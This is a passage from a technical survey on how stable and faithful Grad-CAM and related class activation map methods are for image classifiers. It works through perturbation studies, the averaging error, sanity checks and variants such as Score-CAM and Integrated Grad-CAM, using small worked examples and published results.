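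Across 200 signs from two classes, the smallest perturbation that moved at least one cell was typically about five times as large as the size proven to move none. The network has only four convolutional layers and its images are 48 × 48 pixels, so these sizes don't transfer to a ResNet-50.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, tested Grad-CAM itself on VGG-19, which has a non-linear head, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps and compared the maps for the originally predicted class before and after the change. They scaled each map to sum to 1 and measured how much of the heat overlapped. They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects and counted how often the boxes were wrong.

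| Image | Overlap with original map | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 66.68% |
| Perturbation aimed at the prediction | 0.77 | 67.74% |
| Perturbation aimed at the prediction and the map | 0.64 | 76.02% |

When the perturbation targeted only the prediction, about a quarter of the heat moved, but the maps located objects almost as well as before. This result, from a much larger sample, supports the airliner figure. Targeting the map as well raised the localisation error by 9 percentage points, which is a clear effect but far short of the arbitrary maps that Dombrowski and colleagues obtained with pixel-level methods.

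Subramanya and colleagues may not have come close to the worst case, though. In their formula, the part of the search aimed at the map tries to reduce the map's total heat, but they have already scaled the map to sum to 1, so that total can't change. They must have used a different formula in practice, and it's unclear how strongly that one targeted the map. Both perturbations also changed the predicted label, so the experiment doesn't measure stability in the strict sense.

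In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) found that perturbations designed to change the prediction consistently shifted the highlighted region in VGG-16, two ResNets, InceptionV3 and Xception. Such a shift is compatible with an overlap of 0.77, and it counts against Grad-CAM only if the maps before and after the perturbation explain the same class.

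#### Visible patches

Subramanya and colleagues also pasted a square patch covering 8.2% of the image into a corner. The patch could contain any pattern, so it was easy to see, and its purpose was to make the network predict a particular wrong class. With an ordinary patch, the Grad-CAM map for the wrong class lit up mostly at the patch. They then designed patches that would also keep the heat away from that corner:

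| Network | Heat on ordinary patch | Heat on map-avoiding patch |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 76.3% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% |

An even map would put 8.2% of its heat in the patch area. The patches designed to avoid showing up in the map still produced the chosen wrong class in 78% of the images on VGG-19 and in more than 90% on the other two networks. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 have linear heads, so if their maps came from the final feature maps, their channel weights for the wrong class were fixed, and the patches must have redirected the heat by changing only the features.

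A small patch, however, seems to change the map only locally. *SentiNet* (2018), which uses Grad-CAM to find malicious patches, reports that a perturbation spread over the whole image could reproduce a chosen Grad-CAM map almost exactly, but that one confined to a small region affected the map only near that region.

Another experiment by Subramanya and colleagues fits this finding. They tried to draw heat into the corner opposite the patch, and that corner's share of the heat rose from 1.65% to 7.57%. But the patch's share fell from 77% to 15%, and spreading the lost heat proportionally over the rest of the map would alone have raised the corner's share to about 6%.

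### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) treat it as established that invisible changes to an image can drastically alter explanations while the prediction stays the same. The evidence for this is weaker for Grad-CAM. Of the studies they cite, those by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and Subramanya and colleagues tested it with perturbations that changed the label. Anani and colleagues computed guarantees for 12 methods, including Grad-CAM, on five ImageNet networks. They found the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness in LRP and in RISE, which masks random parts of the image and records the effect on the output.

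*eXIAA* (2025) looks for changes that are hard to see, alter the explanation as much as possible and barely affect the predicted class's probability. Such an attack is much closer to the definition of stability than one that also changes the label.

Maps can also be manipulated by changing the network instead of the image. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, study networks trained to produce misleading maps without losing accuracy, and propose a variant of Grad-CAM that explains differences between class scores. A network trained this way can give misleading maps for unaltered photographs, so testing how the maps respond to small changes in the image may not reveal the problem.

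*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) proposes a defence that combines adversarial training with training on explanations. The paper defines Grad-CAM using the gradient of the class probability, so a perturbation can change the channel weights even when the head is linear.

### When the worst case is the relevant test

Worst-case results matter most when someone can edit the image and has a reason to manipulate the map. Subramanya and colleagues give the example of altered medical records used to charge insurers. Other examples are a heatmap offered as evidence in a dispute and a system like *SentiNet*, where an attacker wants the map to miss the patch. It also matters how much of the image the attacker can change, since a sticker on a road sign covers only a small region, while someone who uploads a file can change every pixel.

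A small worst case is useful even when there is no attacker. If no perturbation up to a given size can change the map much, then camera noise, compression and other changes within that size can't either. A large worst case is much less informative to a user. In the two-sum example, a perturbation of less than one brightness step reversed the map, but random noise would practically never produce that perturbation.

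For a developer checking a classifier on their own photographs, the random-noise measurements are usually more relevant, provided that the noise resembles what the camera and file format introduce. Independent noise in each pixel is a poor substitute for a systematic change, such as a new scanner that makes all images slightly brighter or sharper, because many small changes in the same direction can add up, as they do in a deliberate attack. A hospital that replaces its scanner should compare maps of the same patients from both machines.

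## Does an unstable map mean a wrong explanation?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. This is close to saying that if two nearly identical images get the same prediction but different maps, at least one of the maps is wrong. They give two reasons for wanting similar explanations. The first is that an explanation can be valid around an image only if it stays roughly constant there. The second is that users may want to predict from a heatmap how the network would treat a slightly different photograph, which requires the heatmap to describe the network's behaviour on similar images too.

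Both reasons concern images close to the original. A user who only wants to know why the network gave this photograph its score doesn't obviously need the same explanation to hold for those nearby images.

### How Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured instability

Their measure is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. For the map M(x) of an image x, it is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image:

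L(x) = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

If the image changes by 0.1 and the map changes by 0.5, the ratio is 5. The ratio is larger when a smaller change to the image produces the same change in the map, whereas max-sensitivity measures only how much the map changes. An image just beside a switching point can get a very large ratio, because the map's jump is divided by a tiny distance.

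Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set ε to 0.1 and searched for the worst x′ with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next candidate. They allowed 200 evaluations per image for most methods, but only 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. On handwritten digits, faint random noise hardly changed the predicted class's probability but visibly changed the explanations. On photographs, the search took too much computation to repeat for a whole dataset, so they ran it on a few images. In the example they show, the probability a ResNet gave to "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 before the change to 0.7307 after it, but the two plain gradient maps looked very different.

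Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not test Grad-CAM. In their experiments, the methods that use no gradient were less stable than the gradient-based ones, which is surprising given the objection about local gradients. LIME was the least stable on the digits. Some of its instability may be sampling noise, since LIME draws its masked copies of the image at random. The comparison between methods is also shaky because L, like max-sensitivity, depends on the scale of the map, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't describe putting the methods on a common scale.

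### When the network changes its reasons

One argument is that a faithful map has to reflect how the network computes its score. If the network reaches the same score for two near-identical images through different computations, a map that stays the same must be wrong about at least one of them. On this view, the instability comes from the network, and the map only reveals it.

We can test both positions with a small network. Suppose it has two feature maps, A^1 = (4, 0), which responds to a dog's ear on the left of the photograph, and A^2 = (0, 4), which responds to its tail on the right. If the photograph is brighter than some threshold, the head uses only the average of the ear map. Otherwise, it uses only the average of the tail map. Two photographs have brightness just above and just below the threshold.

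The score is 2 for both photographs. For the brighter one, the gradient is ½ at each cell of the ear map and 0 at each cell of the tail map, so Grad-CAM gives (2, 0). For the darker one, it gives (0, 2). The heat moves from the dog's ear to its tail, so this map would fail any stability test.

Yet both maps are correct. Erasing the ear from the brighter photograph's feature maps lowers the score from 2 to 0, and erasing the tail does nothing. In the darker photograph, the effects are reversed. A method that returned the same map for both photographs would get at least one wrong, so the reply holds in this case.

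It fails for the two-cell network with the maximum head. That network's map made the same jump at a constant score, but erasing the highlighted feature would have lowered the score by only 0.02, so the network had hardly changed what it depended on. A user who saw only the maps and the scores would have to erase the highlighted feature to tell this network from the earlier one.

The ear-and-tail network also supports part of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's argument. The brighter photograph's map implies that weakening the ear lowers the score. That holds for this photograph but not for another that looks the same, so the map is useless as a guide to how the network treats dogs in general. Brightness decides which evidence counts, but neither map marks it, because the score's slope with respect to brightness is zero on both sides of the threshold. A reader would have to compare the two maps to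 learn that the network switches from one kind of evidence to the other.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves consider a classifier that relies partly on background noise, and on different noise in different images. If the purpose is debugging, they accept that an explanation should probably include the noise. If the purpose is to understand the thing in the picture as well as the network, they want the explanation to leave out unstable factors, and this can make it more robust than the network. That is reasonable, but it makes the explanation somewhat less faithful to the network. A doctor given such a map would see the stable signs of a disease but not the scanner artefact that changed the network's decision in this case.

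#### Whether instability belongs to the network alone

If instability were a property of the network alone, different explanation methods should at least agree on which networks are unstable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found that they don't. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared the maps from an early stage of training, when only the top layers had adapted to the task, with the maps after fine-tuning. They kept only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The score is the overlap between the highlighted areas before and after, where 1 means no change:

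| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM multiplies each activation by the positive gradient at the same position. InceptionV3 looks the most stable under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. Only these top two change places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the difference when they call it a complete reversal. The experiment also changed the networks' weights, not the images, so it doesn't measure how maps respond to a perturbed photograph. It is still evidence against blaming every unstable map on the network, because the stability ranking changed with the method even though the networks and images were the same.

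### Stable maps that explain nothing

A map that never changes is useless but has L = 0, the best possible value. A developer can also make any other map as stable as they like by blending it with a fixed picture. For example, if they multiply the map by 0.1 and add 0.9 times a picture of a bright spot in the centre, L falls to a tenth of its old value, but the new map mostly shows the spot.

EigenCAM is an existing method that goes some way in this direction. At each position, the feature maps give one activation per filter. *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification* (2025) describes EigenCAM as projecting these activations onto their first principal component, the single combination of filters that captures the most variation. The map shows how strongly each position expresses that combination. The calculation doesn't use the class score,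 so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, EigenCAM produces the same map for both classes.

So when a perturbation flips the predicted class, the EigenCAM map changes only as much as the dominant pattern in the features changes. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) evaluates continuity, which is robustness to small changes in the input, separately from contrastivity, which is sensitivity to a change in the predicted class. The paper lists structural similarity as the measure for both, but a good method should produce maps with high similarity when the input changes slightly and low similarity when the predicted class changes.

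EigenCAM's maps can still highlight the right object. In many photographs, the strongest pattern in the late feature maps corresponds to the object shown, which is also what the network uses to classify the photograph. The map is then right for a reason unrelated to the class score, so it will look just as convincing when the network relies on something else.

Grad-CAM uses the class score, but its maps may depend on the class less than people assume. *CASE* (2025) reports that many activation-based methods, the family that includes Grad-CAM, produce nearly identical maps for different classes in the same image. Some overlap is legitimate, since a network could distinguish two terrier breeds by different features of the same head. But if a map is stable because it mostly shows where the features are active, it is not evidence of why the network preferred one class.

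### Stability and faithfulness in malware images

Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) measured both properties of Grad-CAM maps in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*. They took the first 50,176 bytes of each of 17,000 malicious programs from 17 families and turned them into images in eight ways. One encoding makes each byte a grey pixel, another colours bytes by category, and a third plots how often each pair of consecutive bytes occurs. For each encoding, they trained a MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to identify each program's family.

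To measure faithfulness, they covered the image's pixels one after another, starting with the brightest in the map, and recorded the probability of the true family. They then repeated this while revealing pixels in the same order on a blank image. The score is the area under the revealing curve minus the area under the covering curve. To measure stability, they added noise with a standard deviation of 5 brightness steps and computed the rank correlation between the old map and the new one.

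| Encoding | Faithfulness (rank) | Stability (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram Polar | 0.229 (1) | 0.687 (7) |
| Entropy Hilbert | 0.121 (2) | 0.818 (6) |
| Byteclass | 0.118 (3) | 0.944 (1) |
| Bigram Cartesian | 0.106 (4) | 0.835 (5) |
| HIT | 0.095 (5) | 0.889 (4) |
| Spiral | 0.081 (6) | 0.547 (8) |
| Grayscale | 0.056 (7) | 0.934 (2) |
| Byteclass Hilbert | 0.053 (8) | 0.917 (3) |

The table doesn't support claims as strong as Bhavikatti and Stamp's that the two rankings are nearly inverse and that there is a fundamental tension between correct explanations and robust ones. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.33, which often occurs by chance with only eight items. Without Spiral, which does badly on both measures, the correlation is −0.61, but there is no good reason to leave it out. Byteclass ranks first for stability and third for faithfulness, so it is evidently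 possible to score well on both.

The table is also hard to read as a trade-off within Grad-CAM, because the explanation method is the same in every row while the pictures and the trained network differ. The networks were right between 43% and 69% of the time. The faithfulness column partly measures their confidence in the true family, because a network that gives that family a low probability even for the intact image can't earn a high score, however good its map is.

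Grayscale's maps were among the most stable but also among the least faithful, while Bigram Polar's were the most faithful but nearly the least stable. Someone who chose an encoding only by the stability of its maps could therefore have ended up with one whose maps were among the least faithful.

### How averaging puts heat in the wrong place

The errors so far have involved comparing two images. Grad-CAM can also be wrong about a single unmodified image, because it averages the gradient over positions.

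Suppose a network has one feature map with a left and a right cell, and its activations are (2, 6). A single fully connected layer reads the two cells with weights 1 and 0. The score is 1 × 2 + 0 × 6 = 2, and the right cell plays no part in it. The gradients are equal to the weights, (1, 0), and their average is ½. The Grad-CAM map is therefore

½ · (2, 6) = (1, 3)

The brightest cell has no effect on the network's score. If the second weight were −0.2 instead of 0, the average would be 0.4 and the map would be (0.8, 2.4), so the brightest cell would have lowered the score.

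No perturbation test would detect a problem here. The head is linear, so the channel weight is ½ for every image, and a small change in the activations causes a correspondingly small change in the map.

Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM as a remedy. It skips the averaging, and in the example it gives (2, 0), which adds up to the score. They prove that for any network whose convolutional layers feed into one fully connected layer, the HiResCAM values at the last convolutional layer are exactly the terms the network adds up to get the score, apart from a constant. With more than one fully connected layer, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee.

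Draelos and Carin measured Grad-CAM's error on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM coincide when pooling is used. On the ResNet variant, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the network's real contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was 0 throughout, as the proof requires. These distances show that Grad-CAM was wrong, but it's hard to tell from them how wrong its maps would look to a viewer.

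People seem to prefer Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's, although Grad-CAM's are less faithful. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which was which, and the workers more often chose the Grad-CAM map as the one focused on the object in 18 of the 20 object classes. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn object outlines. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the heat over more of the object than the network used. This looks like an improvement in a photograph, but in chest CT scans it made a network appear to have diagnosed lung problems from the heart and the body wall, whereas HiResCAM placed the evidence in the lungs.

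The averaging error cannot occur in a network with global average pooling directly above the chosen layer, even if non-linear layers follow the pooling, as they do in the malware networks. Bhavikatti and Stamp computed both kinds of map for those networks, and in the examples they show, the values differed by 0.00000004 on average. They attribute the agreement to the small 7 × 7 feature maps, but the pooling layer is enough to explain it, and the remaining difference looks like rounding. VGG-type networks lack this pooling layer, so the error can occur in them.

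### Heat where the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct explanation is known in advance. They took a VGG-16, removed its last pooling step, and permanently set to zero all the weights through which the first fully connected layer reads the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of each feature map. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, can't affect the output, and they call this region the dead zone. After training on ImageNet, the masked network still had the correct class among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% without the mask.

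For the test they made two sets of 100 pictures, one of spliced photographs and one of generated images. Each picture has one animal at the top and another of the same kind at the bottom. Each map is treated as a vector, and its score is the length of its dead-zone part as a percentage of the length of the whole map. A correct map would score 0.

| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
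|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The score uses lengths, so these numbers are not percentages of heat. A perfectly even map would score 49, the square root of the dead zone's share of the area. Grad-CAM did a good deal better than that, but it still highlighted animals that the network could not have seen. EigenCAM, which does not use the class score, did slightly worse than an even map. Ablation-CAM uses no gradient and made much the same error as Grad-CAM, so the error comes from giving a whole feature map one weight, however that weight is computed.

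The dead zone is also a counterexample to the claim that instability always comes from the network. If someone repaints only the bottom 54 rows of a picture, the score and the channel weights can't change, because they depend only on the rows that the head reads. But the feature maps do change, and so does the heatmap. The basis for the network's score is provably the same before and after, so the change in the heatmap comes entirely from Grad-CAM.

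HiResCAM gets a perfect score and avoids false highlights in this network, but it misses some real evidence. It blanks out every part of the map that lies over the masked feature rows, which is 61% of the image, although only 24% is hidden from the network. The other blanked-out pixels do influence the network's score, through filters whose receptive fields extend beyond their own cells.

#### A theorem about untrained networks

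Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a simpler network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a max-pooling step, and one linear layer that ignores the bottom half of the feature maps. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position (i, j) is at least

(V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/16π) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

Here τ is the standard deviation of the random weights, h × w is the size of the feature maps, h′ × w′ is their size after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the norm of the image patch that the filters cover at that position. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not black, and it is the same on both sides of the wall.

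The theorem is less damaging than it sounds. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes negative values, so the expected value at a cell is positive unless the cell is always zero. In an untrained network, the weighted sum at an unseen position is as likely to be negative as positive, so about half of all random networks would show nothing there. The theorem does show that position matters only through the brightness of the patch, because Grad-CAM has no term for whether the head reads a position. The experiment shows that training doesn't fix this, at least in a network with such an abrupt cutoff between read and unread positions. In an ordinary VGG-16, the weights for different positions differ less drastically, so the error is presumably smaller.

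### What the randomisation checks test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Grad-CAM passed both, which partly explains its reputation for reliability.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. If the map looks the same with random weights, it can't be explaining what the network learned. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has learned no real connection between images and classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

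Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and a version of Grad-CAM multiplied by it failed. The maps from the two methods that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. This is close to decisive evidence against those two methods.

Passing the weight test means much less. On a network with CAM's head, the test's first step overwrites the numbers that Grad-CAM uses as channel weights, so we would expect the map to change. How much it changes depends on the measure. On Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, the structural similarity between Grad-CAM's original and randomised maps stayed high, as it did for the two methods that failed. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) collects further criticisms of the test, including that its result can depend on the order in which the layers are randomised and on how the maps are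 processed beforehand.

A method that returned new random pixels every time would also pass this test, because its maps would never match, but it would fail any stability test. A method that always returned the same map would fail this test and pass the stability test. Requiring both properties rules out these two extremes, but it would not catch the averaging error. Grad-CAM would pass the randomisation test on the masked VGG, because randomising the fully connected layers would change its channel weights and therefore its map, yet the trained network's map would still mark animals in the masked area. Finding that error requires altering the highlighted area and checking whether the score changes.

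## Does averaging gradients, or replacing them, give better maps?

A Grad-CAM channel weight gives the effect of slightly strengthening one pattern in one image. Users usually want to know something broader. Researchers have tried to provide it by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image, by averaging it along a path from a blank baseline to the image, or by dropping the gradient and measuring how the score changes when a feature map is removed.

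All three approaches still give each feature map a single weight, so they can still highlight areas that the head ignores, as Ablation-CAM did in the masked VGG-16. They can improve little in a network with CAM's head, where the gradient already gives the exact effect of a change of any size. They could help more with non-linear heads. In the two-cell example with the maximum head, a 1% change in the activations moves Grad-CAM's map from (2, 0) to (0, 2), while the exact Shapley values move only from (1.01, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.01).

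### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, and averages the n gradient maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_s M(x + ε_s)

Each ε_s is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The result estimates how the score typically responds to small changes across images near x, and computing it takes n forward and n backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10–20% of the brightness range, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps only by eye, and they acknowledged that the noise might sharpen maps for some other reason, such as affecting some textures more than others.

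In *Smooth Grad-CAM++*, Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues (2019) combined this idea with Grad-CAM++. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) had designed Grad-CAM++ for photographs containing several objects of the same class, which Grad-CAM often fails to locate properly. Grad-CAM++ still takes its derivatives at a single image. According to *Model Doctor* (2021), the smoothed version averages the gradients from many slightly perturbed copies of that image, then applies the Grad-CAM++ weighting to the average.

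In the two-cell example, noise in the image makes the two averages, 2 and 1.98, fluctuate. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between them. Pattern 1 then has the larger average in a share Φ(0.02/s) of the copies, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its averaged weight is half that share. Multiplying the averaged weights by the original feature maps gives:

| s | Channel weights | Map before | Map after |
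|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.50, 0.00 | (2.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 2.00) |
| 0.02 | 0.42, 0.08 | (1.68, 0.31) | (0.31, 1.68) |
| 0.2 | 0.27, 0.23 | (1.08, 0.91) | (0.91, 1.08) |

Noise much smaller than the gap of 0.02 changes nothing. When the noise is ten times the gap, both weights are close to 1/4 and each cell moves by 0.17 instead of 2. The map is then close to the exact Shapley values.

These figures assume an unlimited number of copies. With 50 copies and s = 0.2, pattern 2 has about a one-in-four chance of winning more often than pattern 1, which would make the right side brighter. The brightest spot can therefore differ between two runs on the same photograph. Reusing the same noise for every image removes this source of instability.

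On a network with CAM's head, averaging the gradients doesn't change the map, but averaging the finished maps does, because it also averages the feature maps.

### Averaging along a path from a baseline

Integrated gradients compares the image x with a baseline x′, usually a black picture, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them. The attribution for input value i is

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

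The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they explain how the input's score differs from the baseline's. The method also satisfies a condition that Sundararajan and colleagues called sensitivity. *IS-CAM* (2020) states that under this condition, a feature must get a non-zero attribution if it differs between the input and the baseline and the predictions differ too. In practice, a sum over m steps approximates the integral and requires m forward and m backward passes.

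One can apply the same formula to feature maps by scaling all activations up from zero. In the example with the maximum head, the averages at point t of the path are 2t and 1.98t. Pattern 1 has the larger average along the whole path, so the average gradient equals the gradient at the end. The map is therefore still (2, 0) before the perturbation and (0, 2) after it, so path averaging does not reduce this jump.

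The same is true of any ReLU head without bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its sums). Multiplying all activations by the same positive number never changes which units are on, so the gradient stays constant along the path. VGG-16's head does have biases, so some of its units can switch along the path, but this won't necessarily balance a near tie.

#### Repairing saturation

Path averaging does repair saturation. Suppose the head adds the two averages but caps the score at 1. The averages add up to 3.98, which is above the cap, so every gradient is zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. Averaging over noisy copies helps only if the noise is strong enough to bring the sum below 1.

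Along the path from zero activation, each cell has a gradient of 1/2 until the sum of the averages reaches 1, about a quarter of the way up, and zero after that. The average gradient is therefore about 0.126, and the map is

0.126 · (4, 3.96) ≈ (0.50, 0.50)

The values add up to the score of 1, and they hardly move when the two strengths swap.

#### Integrated Grad-CAM

Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, took a different path. It runs through images, not activations, from a black picture to the photograph. If x_t is the photograph at a fraction t of full brightness, the map is

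M = ∫₀¹ ReLU( Σ_k (Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij) · (A^k(x_t) − A^k(x′)) ) dt

with the gradients taken at x_t. This amounts to averaging the Grad-CAM maps of progressively brighter copies, as *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) also notes.

Its effect on the two-cell example therefore depends on the layers below the head. If dimming the photograph weakens both patterns in proportion, pattern 1 remains stronger at every brightness and the jump remains. If pattern 2 is stronger in the dimmer copies, the map highlights both sides, but only because the two patterns happen to respond differently to brightness.

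The formula also only partly corrects for saturation. Recovering the full change in the score requires multiplying each gradient by the increase in activation since the previous step, as in a Riemann–Stieltjes integral. Integrated Grad-CAM instead multiplies it by the whole activation at that step. Suppose activations grow in proportion to brightness, and the head responds to one feature map at every brightness but to another only up to 20% of full brightness. The formula then gives the first map half of its true contribution and the second a tenth. Rescaling removes the common factor, but the saturated feature still gets only a fifth of its proper share relative to the other.

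Sattarzadeh and colleagues tested the method on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. The share of heat inside the objects' annotated areas rose from 55.44% to 55.94% on VGG-16 and from 60.08% to 60.41% on ResNet-50. They also showed the networks only the 15% of pixels that each map ranked highest. On average, the score fell by 47.96% on VGG-16 (49.47% for Grad-CAM) and by 34.49% on ResNet-50 (35.80% for Grad-CAM).

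These gains are small, and Sattarzadeh and colleagues reported no margins of error and did not measure stability. The ResNet-50 gain is unlikely to have come from better gradients. If the maps came from the output of the last block, the gradients were the same at every step, and the method only averaged the feature maps of darker copies of the image. Each map took 54.8 milliseconds with 20 steps, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

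### Removing or masking feature maps

Ablation-CAM's weight for feature map k, as *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives it, is

α_k = (y − y_k) / y

where y_k is the score without feature map k. This measures how much the score depends on a pattern when all the others are still there. It takes one pass per feature map, so 512 for the last layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50, although only the head has to run again.

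In the example with the maximum head, removing A^1 lowers the score from 2 to 1.98, and removing A^2 changes nothing. The weights are therefore 0.01 and 0, and the map is (0.04, 0). After the perturbation, the map is (0, 0.04). These small values correctly show that the network barely depends on either pattern alone, but rescaling turns the maps into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the viewer sees the same flip as before.

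Ablation-CAM avoids saturation only when removing a single feature map brings the score out of the flat region. The capped head is a counterexample to the argument by Ablation-CAM's inventors, repeated in *Cluster-CAM*, that the method is immune to saturation. Either pattern alone keeps the score at its cap of 1, so removing one has no effect, both weights are zero, and the map is blank.

Ablation-CAM can also do worse than Grad-CAM in cases that Grad-CAM handles correctly. In the additive head, two patterns with average activations of 2 and 1 contribute exactly 2 and 1 to the score. Ablation-CAM gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which already reflect how active each pattern is. Multiplying these weights by the activations counts the activation twice, so the map shows a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

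#### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, measure instead what the network makes of an image in which only one feature map's region is left. They enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, rescale it to the range from 0 to 1, and multiply the image by it. They then run the network on each masked image and subtract the score for a baseline image. A softmax over all feature maps turns the differences C_k into weights:

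α_k = exp(C_k) / Σ_j exp(C_j)

This takes one pass of the whole network per feature map.

Suppose masking leaves exactly one pattern each time in the two-cell example. With a baseline score of 0, the differences are 2 and 1.98, the weights are 0.505 and 0.495, and the map is (2.02, 1.96) before the perturbation and (1.96, 2.02) after it. Score-CAM succeeds where Ablation-CAM fails because each pattern alone is enough for a high score.

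A drawback of the softmax is that it gives every feature map a positive weight. A third pattern with no effect on the score would have a difference of 0 but still get a weight of 0.06. A pattern that counts against the class also gets a positive weight, so the final ReLU can no longer remove it. If the formula uses class probabilities instead of logits, no two differences can be more than 1 apart, so the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest. The map is then close to a plain average of the feature maps, whatever the class.

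Wang and colleagues motivate the method with an example from VGG-16. They masked the image with each of three feature maps, and the map with the largest Grad-CAM weight, 0.035, raised the score least. They call this false confidence. But a channel weight is a slope, which Grad-CAM multiplies by the activation, so the map with the largest weight need not make the largest contribution.

The main test in the Score-CAM paper used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and kept half of the pixels in each. The class score fell by 31.5% on average with Score-CAM, 45.5% with Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The difference is large, but the test favors Score-CAM because it masks the image with a heatmap and measures the class score, which is also how Score-CAM chooses its weights.

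### The two examples side by side

| Method | Maximum head: before | Maximum head: after | Capped head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | blank |
| Noisy copies, s = 0.2 | (1.08, 0.91) | (0.91, 1.08) | blank |
| Path from zero activation | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Ablation-CAM | (0.04, 0) | (0, 0.04) | blank |
| Score-CAM, perfect masking | (2.02, 1.96) | (1.96, 2.02) | (2, 1.98) |
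| Exact Shapley values | (1.01, 0.99) | (0.99, 1.01) | (0.50, 0.50) |

Noise averaging fixes the sudden jump but not the saturation, and path averaging does the reverse. The choice between them therefore depends on which problem the map has. Score-CAM fixes both in these examples, but only because every pattern in them supports the class.

### Expected Grad-CAM

Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, tried to fix both problems at once. They replace the black baseline with random pictures from a reference dataset, take the gradient at a random point between each picture and the photograph, and add smoothing. Written out, the weight is

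w_k = (1/n) Σ_s κ · A^k(x − x′_s) · ∂y/∂A^k, averaged over positions

where x′_s is the s-th reference picture, κ is the smoothing factor, and the gradient comes from the blend x′_s + t_s(x − x′_s), with t_s drawn at random between 0 and 1.

Random references do help with the maximum head. Suppose that pattern 1 leads by 1 in half of the reference pictures, pattern 2 leads by 1 in the other half, and the activations change linearly along each path. Pattern 1 then leads throughout the paths that start from the first half, and for the last 2% of those that start from the second, so it leads 51% of the time overall. The averaged gradients are about 0.255 for pattern 1 and 0.245 for pattern 2, which gives a balanced map. The full method differs from this calculation because its weight already includes an activation, and it then multiplies by the feature map again, as Ablation-CAM does.

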